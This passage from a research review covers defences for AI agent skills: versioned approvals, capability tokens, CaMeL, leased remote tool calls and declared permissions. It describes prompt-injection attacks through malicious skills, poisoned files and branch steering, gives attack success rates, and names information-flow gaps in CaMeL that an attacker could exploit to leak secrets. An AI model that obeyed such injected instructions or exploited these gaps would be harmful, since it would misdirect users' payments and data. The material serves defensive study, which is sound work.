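where *A*(now) is the set of effects that current policies and the dependencies' own declared limits allow. The approval must also be unexpired and unused. The same limits apply whether the agent pays through a banking tool, a web browser or a typed command. If the system can't tell what a command will do, it refuses to run it.

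When the helper changes to version 2.2, *ρ* changes too, and the old approval no longer matches. ClosureBound then blocks the payment or asks for a new approval, showing what has changed if it can. It never edits the old approval. Harmless updates have the same effect, so they could lead to many approval requests. Zhu and Wang suggest that a policy could approve a range of versions in advance, but the user would then be trusting versions that nobody had reviewed.

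### What the evaluation tested

Zhu and Wang wrote 40 scenarios, 32 unsafe and 8 harmless, and ran them through ClosureBound and five weaker versions of it.

| What the system checks | Unsafe actions allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The skill's description of itself | 32 |
| The skill's own identity | 26 |
| The whole closure, when the skill loads | 20 |
| The effect, just before the action | 16 |
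| The closure and effect, during preparation only | 8 |
| The closure and effect, at both times (ClosureBound) | 0 |

All six versions handled the harmless scenarios correctly. The table shows why the second check matters, but its numbers aren't detection rates, because the scenarios were designed to expose the missing checks. A search of all 84,608 states of a small model of the approval process found no violation of its rules. A full check took about 0.12 milliseconds, excluding network access, file reading and signature checks.

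These tests didn't use a language model, real payments or a working agent. The implementation isn't public, so other researchers can't rerun the tests.

The main difficulty in practice would be finding the whole closure. Of the 549 public skills from Anthropic and OpenAI that the paper examined, 526 came with extra files, but only 21 of those named every extra file in SKILL.md. None of the 549 had a header field for dependencies. ClosureBound's guarantees fail if it misses a dependency that matters.

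Zhu and Wang acknowledge this and several other limits. ClosureBound controls only actions that pass through it. If a service changes its software but not its address, the record may stay the same. The system also can't guarantee that a bank carries out a payment exactly once. If the connection fails after the agent sends the request, the system records the outcome as unknown.

### Skills that meet only in the agent's context

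ClosureBound starts from one skill and follows its links. The email reader and the email sender weren't linked, so the sender's closure wouldn't include the reader.

The proofs assume that the closure contains everything that can influence a protected action. Taken literally, this would include the reader, because its output led the agent to send the contract amounts. But the paper gives no method for finding an influence that arises only when a model reads some text, and it treats finding every dependency in free prose as outside the system's scope. None of its 40 scenarios involves unrelated skills that combine in the agent's context, so there is no evidence that ClosureBound can detect these combinations.

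ClosureBound's limits on effects could still prevent some of the harm. If the user had approved emails only to certain colleagues, it would have blocked the message to the attacker, whichever skill had misled the agent. The prescription case is harder because the summary goes to the right doctor for the right purpose and lacks only a warning. ClosureBound can require an action to have exact contents, but nobody could specify the correct summary before the agent had written it.

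Zhu and Wang also allow a container, a fixed bundle of software, to stand in for dependencies that the system can't list individually. A container holding all of a user's skills could presumably bring unrelated skills into one record, so a change to any of them would require a new approval. But this would only keep the combination fixed, even if it was unsafe. If a hospital had approved the three altered prescription skills as a suite, the record would still match every time the agent left out the warning.

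## Limiting what an installed skill can do with capability tokens

Reviews, signatures and version checks will all let some harmful skills through, so it also matters how much an agent can do while following one. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), all of a skill's power comes from the agent's ambient authority, meaning the permissions that apply to every request the agent makes, no matter who prompted it.

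Suppose an accountant's agent can read all the company's files and send email. The accountant installs a skill for summarising invoices, which requires reading one folder and sending one email to Priya, the accountant's manager. If the skill also contained an instruction to open the payroll folder, the file system would allow the agent to do so, because the request would come from the accountant's own agent.

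With capabilities, the agent would hold only the two rights the job requires. A capability is a reference to a specific resource that also grants the right to use it. A capability token is a capability in a form that programs can send to each other. It often has an expiry time, and cryptography protects it against forgery. Software outside the model checks the token, so the check works even if a skill has misled the model.

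### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains the need for capabilities with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler could write debugging notes to a file that the user named. To let the compiler record statistics, the company also gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which held the billing records too. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

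The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the user and the company and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, since some users might have good reasons to write to that directory, and the company could add other sensitive files later. Tymshare changed the system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

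In Hardy's solution, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

An agent that follows a skill's instructions with the user's permissions is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Hardy's solution is harder to apply here because the accountant asks for a summary in ordinary English and passes no capabilities with the request. Some part of the system has to work out, without relying on the skill, which capabilities the job needs.

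### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that its holder can restrict but not expand. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a fingerprint from a secret key and a message. Suppose the company's invoice archive has a secret key *K*. It can build a token for the accountant's agent in four steps:

*σ*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
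*σ*₁ = HMAC(*σ*₀, "folder: November")
*σ*₂ = HMAC(*σ*₁, "operation: read")
*σ*₃ = HMAC(*σ*₂, "expires: 10:15")

The token contains the identifier, the three conditions and *σ*₃, but none of the earlier values. The archive checks the token by recomputing the chain from *K*, then confirms that the request meets every condition. The agent can add a condition by using *σ*₃ as the next key, without contacting the archive. To remove the expiry time, it would need *σ*₂, which it can't work out from *σ*₃.

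An agent with a broad macaroon, a type of capability token, could give a skill's script a copy that works only for November's invoices. The agent can also add a condition requiring fresh proof from another service, such as evidence that the accountant is still logged in. Macaroons take so little computation to make that each can expire after a few seconds, which reduces the need to revoke stolen ones.

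Only a service that knows *K* can check a macaroon, and anyone who steals a copy can use it within its conditions. The runtime also has to narrow the token before the agent reads the skill, because an agent misled by the skill could keep using the broad token.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that works out an agent's steps from the user's request. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the system builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. A privileged model reads the request and writes a short program, but never sees any documents. A quarantined model reads the documents and returns values such as names and amounts, but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

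If the accountant asked for a summary of November's invoices to go to Priya, the program might look like this:

```
files = read_folder("Invoices/November")
rows = query_quarantined_llm("List supplier, amount and status", files)
send_email(to="priya@example.com", body=rows)
```

An instruction hidden in an invoice might put false text in the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. Separating the models still isn't enough, because if the program had to look up Priya's address in a document, an attacker who could edit that document could change the address.

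CaMeL therefore attaches tags, which its designers call capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others takes on their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the values and their tags. An email policy might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the message. These data tags differ from Hardy's capabilities, which are rights that a program holds.

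### CaMeL's results and later criticism

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated jobs such as banking and booking travel.

Other researchers have since got lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack.

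In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with and without the policies to measure how much of the loss came from them. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. Some runs with attacks didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
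| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

With only 16 different tasks, each completion rate could be off by more than 20 points. Still, the policies seem to have stopped a handful of attacks while also preventing nearly half the tasks that were completed without them. Separating the two models had already stopped most attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needed a tool or file that the task's program would never use.

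Tasks can go unfinished because of the model's errors as well as the policies. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 often retrieved the right information and then stopped, because the model had written a valid but incomplete program. A better model might avoid those failures, but not the ones where a policy forbids a step the task requires.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks its tags. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition holds, CaMeL tags the variable when it changes but not when it stays the same. The unchanged value then looks public, even though it reveals that the condition was false. CaMeL also retries after some errors, and the retry code runs outside the tracking. An attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time by observing which attempts fail.

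CaMeL's designers had acknowledged that they lacked a formal proof and called one a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent, Randori, whose interpreter has a computer-checked proof. Someone who controls only a document can't write the kind of program that exploits these gaps in CaMeL, but a skill's author might be able to if the privileged model reads the skill.

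### Which side of the boundary a skill falls on

CaMeL treats the user's request and the system prompt as trusted. It treats most of what the agent reads later as untrusted, although it can make exceptions for the output of chosen tools. A skill doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the user chose it but someone else wrote it.

Li and colleagues note that skill instructions enter the context with the same standing as the system prompt. If CaMeL followed this practice, the privileged model would read SKILL.md and write its program from it, including any malicious step. The tags might even help the attacker, because CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, trusts any value written directly into the program. If the model copied an attacker's email address from the skill into the program, the address would pass a policy meant to block addresses from untrusted documents. A policy that listed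 the permitted addresses would still block it.

If CaMeL treated the skill as untrusted, only the quarantined model could read it. That model returns values and can't add steps, so the agent couldn't follow the skill. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of CaMeL and of FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Both have trouble when untrusted data specifies the actions to take.

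Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, define the limit more exactly. If *S*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the data is *d*, the task is data-independent when

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

taken over every possible *d*. In other words, at least one fixed sequence of actions works whatever the data turns out to be. Summarising a folder can meet this condition if the program passes the contents along without depending on them. Following a skill that the planner hasn't read can't meet it, because different skills require different actions.

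A few of AgentDojo's banking tasks resemble following a skill, and attacks on these tasks succeeded against both CaMeL and Randori. In one task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, the model running CaMeL wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, and an attack succeeded. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. In both cases, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

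Randori can perform such tasks only because its programs are allowed to "endorse" a value, which means treating untrusted data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the attack failed, but so did the genuine task. They think no defence that tracks where data came from can solve this problem. CaMeL's threat model also excludes payments directed by a document. That limit is reasonable for a system meant to protect a user's own request, but it leaves out the main question about skills.

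CaMeL would still help with a benign skill. The privileged model could read the invoice skill as trusted instructions, while the quarantined model read the invoices. This would give the agent a separate channel for data, which the skill format lacks, so malicious instructions hidden in an invoice couldn't add steps to the job.

Untrusted data can still influence which steps the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the invoice skill told the agent to pay urgent bills at once and list the rest, an attacker could get a false invoice paid by marking it "urgent". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents, also allows untrusted data to affect which path in the plan the agent follows, but not to add a new path.

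### Leases for remote tools

A skill may also direct an agent to tools on someone else's server. The user typically gives the agent access through OAuth, a standard for letting one program use an account on another service. OAuth authorizes the agent to use the server but doesn't verify which program on the server will handle the request. For example, the server's operator might have gone back to an older version with a known flaw. This resembles a rollback attack, except that the old program runs on the server and the user never downloads it.

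Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, address this with a short-lived capability token that they call a lease. Several programs take part in issuing and checking it:

- The **host**, which is the agent's runtime, states the limits of the call: the tool, the operation, the data, the permitted parameters and any other services the tool may contact.
- The **verifier** examines evidence of which program the server is running and in what state, then signs a result with an expiry time.
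- The **lease issuer**, a separate service, checks the OAuth authorisation, the host's limits and the verifier's result. It signs a lease that covers only what both the user's side and the server's operator allow.
- The **gate**, which the server's operator controls, checks the lease immediately before the tool runs.

The lease is tied to a key the agent holds, so a thief who copies the lease can't use it without that key. It is also tied to the program the verifier examined. Its lifetime depends on the risk. Reading harmless data may need only OAuth, while a payment might need a lease that works once. A sensitive call may also require a receipt, which records what the tool did but can't undo it.

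The gate first checks the OAuth token, then the lease's signature, expiry time and policy versions. It confirms that the sender holds the right key, that the verifier examined the right program recently enough, and that nobody is improperly reusing the lease. Finally, it compares the request with the lease's limits. If any check fails, the tool doesn't run.

### The invoice skill under a lease

Suppose the invoice archive and the company's email service both require leases, and company policy forbids copying invoices to outside sites. The skill's author is honest, but has added a step that backs up the invoices to a cloud service and a rule that any invoice with an order number counts as approved.

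| Request | What the leases allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice in the November folder | Reading that folder until 10:15 | The gate allows it |
| Upload the invoices to the cloud service | No uploads | The issuer refuses a lease |
| Email Priya a summary that lists a disputed invoice as approved | One email to Priya | The gate allows it, and Priya pays the invoice |

The agent can't use its reading lease for the upload, because the lease doesn't cover that operation. It could request a new lease, though, and the host writes the limits after the model has chosen a call. Without the company's policy, the host might write limits that permit the upload, and the issuer would then have no basis for refusing the lease. The protection therefore comes from the policy, which was set independently of the skill. Ding and colleagues say their system doesn't address prompt injection or mistakes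 in the host's planning.

No lease could prevent the third outcome without also blocking correct summaries. As with the prescription summary that lacked a warning, the message goes to the right person for the right purpose. A malicious author could deliberately cause the same result. CaMeL would have the same problem, because its policies check where data comes from and where it goes, not whether a summary is true. A related problem is that data can leak through permitted destinations, as in the signed tool that Aun and colleagues built.

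A rule covering the whole job could still reduce the harm. CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before any tool runs. If the agent were making the payment itself, a company could require a person to confirm the invoice first. When a program breaks such a rule, the checker produces an example of the violation, which the model can use to add the missing step.

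### What the tests of ACLE-MCP found

Ding and colleagues tested four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or changing a request partway through. They ran each ten times under five sets of checks. Every harmless task succeeded under all five.

| Checks | Misuse blocked |
|---|---|
| OAuth only | 0% |
| OAuth and one examination of the server at connection | 0% |
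| Rules on tools, parameters and the order of calls | 83% |
| Short-lived tokens with no examination of the server | 67% |
| ACLE-MCP | 100% |

Another test removed parts of the system one at a time and ran 190 attacks. The complete system blocked them all. Removing the proof that the sender held the right key let 20 attacks through, and removing receipts let 40 through.

When the gate accepted only checks made in the last 50 milliseconds, it blocked every attack that changed the server's program between the check and the call. It blocked 60% of these attacks when checks could be up to half a second old, and none when they could be up to five seconds old. The exact figures depend on how the researchers timed the attacks, but a single check at the start of a session clearly gives little protection against a later change.

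These results don't show how well the system would resist a real attacker, because the researchers devised the attacks themselves and the main tests simulated the OAuth login and the examination of the server. A separate trial with a real login service and a real MCP server worked, but the researchers describe the whole system as a prototype. The checks were quick. With them, 95% of ordinary calls finished within 15.3 milliseconds, compared with 12.2 milliseconds without them.

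The gate also protects only calls that pass through it. A script in the skill's folder runs on the accountant's own computer and needs to be confined separately.

### Who sets the permissions at first install

A skill's author knows best what the skill needs, but is also the person the permissions are meant to restrain. The standard's "allowed-tools" field only lets the tools it lists run without a permission prompt, and *Beyond Maliciousness* adds that every repository that installs the skill also gets the author's list.

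*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined eleven agent frameworks and found that eight let users configure which actions need approval. Any framework that considered a skill's origin used it only to grant permission. For example, OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs included in an installed skill.

Bhardwaj proposes that skill authors declare every capability their skill needs. Software would check the declaration against the skill's behaviour before installation, and a sandbox would then enforce it. This would stop an invoice skill from using the network without declaring it. But a malicious author could declare network access and say the skill uses it to look up exchange rates. The declaration would be accurate, and the user would still have to decide whether to believe the reason.

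*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested declared permissions on attacks from Skill-Inject. The system checks each tool call against a skill's list of permissions and can allow it, deny it or prompt the user to decide. When the agent tries to run a command or script, a language model first works out which permissions that requires. In one case, a skill for editing documents included an instruction to run a backup script that would have sent the document to an outside server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the skill's list didn't include sending data to the web.

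| Agent | Attacks that fitted the task: before, after | Obvious attacks: before, after | Tasks completed: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% | 93%, 93% |
| Codex | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% | 98%, 78% |
| Claude Code | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% | 71%, 71% |

Pan and colleagues approved every permission on a skill's list, and argue that real users would stop more attacks by refusing some. That is plausible, but the researchers also wrote the lists themselves from clean copies of the skills, which favoured SkillGuard because a malicious author would write the list to suit the attack. Even with accurate lists, more than half the attacks that fitted the task still worked on Gemini CLI. The researchers say some permissions need finer limits, such as a list of approved addresses for a skill that may use the web.

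Users could set permissions themselves, but it would be a lot of work. The skills in the test needed 7.4 permissions each on average, so someone with 20 similar skills would have about 148 to consider. In a separate sample from a public marketplace, three-quarters of the permissions Pan and colleagues rated were classed as "dangerous" or "system". Requiring approval for all of these would produce constant requests.

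Permissions fixed at installation are also broader than most tasks require. *SkillScope* (2026) describes this as over-privilege that depends on the task. If the invoice skill can also send payment reminders to customers, it needs permission to email them only when it is sending reminders, but a permission fixed at installation applies to every task.

CaMeL and ACLE-MCP avoid this by deciding permissions when the task runs, so a newly installed skill could start with none. Someone still has to write the general rules these systems apply. A company can write them once for all its staff, but people using an agent at home would probably depend on the defaults set by its developer.

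### What narrow permissions cost

Enforcing permissions reduces task completion much more for some agents than for others. In the SkillGuard test, Codex completed 32 of 41 tasks with the permissions in place and 40 without them, while the other two agents completed as many with them as without. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, another system that enforces policies, went from completing 15 of 21 messaging tasks to completing 8, while CaMeL completed 7.

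The TypeGuard paper says that many of these tasks involve data transfers that no secure policy would allow, and it suggests asking the user in those cases. This is partly a criticism of the benchmark, since an agent may be right to refuse a task that requires it to obey a stranger's document. But people give agents such a task every time they install a skill.

In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved" and that users have to write and maintain the policies. It also warns that frequent approval requests tire people out. Willison hopes that good defaults and a clear interface will make the approach practical.

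Tallam and Miller suggest asking the user for approval less often by sorting actions into three levels of risk. Reading ordinary data would need no approval, and changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved. Sending email or money would need stronger approval. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it with CaMeL.

FIDES reduces this drawback in another way, by hiding untrusted data from the planner only when seeing it would limit what the agent may do next. It can also show the planner a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues found that, with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. It also stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies.

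Randori's endorsements recover some tasks too. With GPT-5.2 and its protections on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with policies. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a model could endorse too much, but note that it decides what to endorse before it sees any untrusted data. This doesn't protect against an untrustworthy skill in the planner's context, because the skill's author could ask for the endorsement.

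Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance under CaMeL. They normally look at the screen before each action, but CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program without seeing the screen. Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare many alternative steps in advance, and their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

These drawbacks matter less for a narrow, repetitive job. The invoice skill uses the same folder and recipient every month, so the accountant could set its permissions once and rarely see a request for more. A skill that handles incoming email might need to open any attachment, write to anyone and change any calendar entry. Permissions that broad would give an attacker many ways to do harm, while narrower ones would make the agent ask for approval for much of the work it was supposed to take over.
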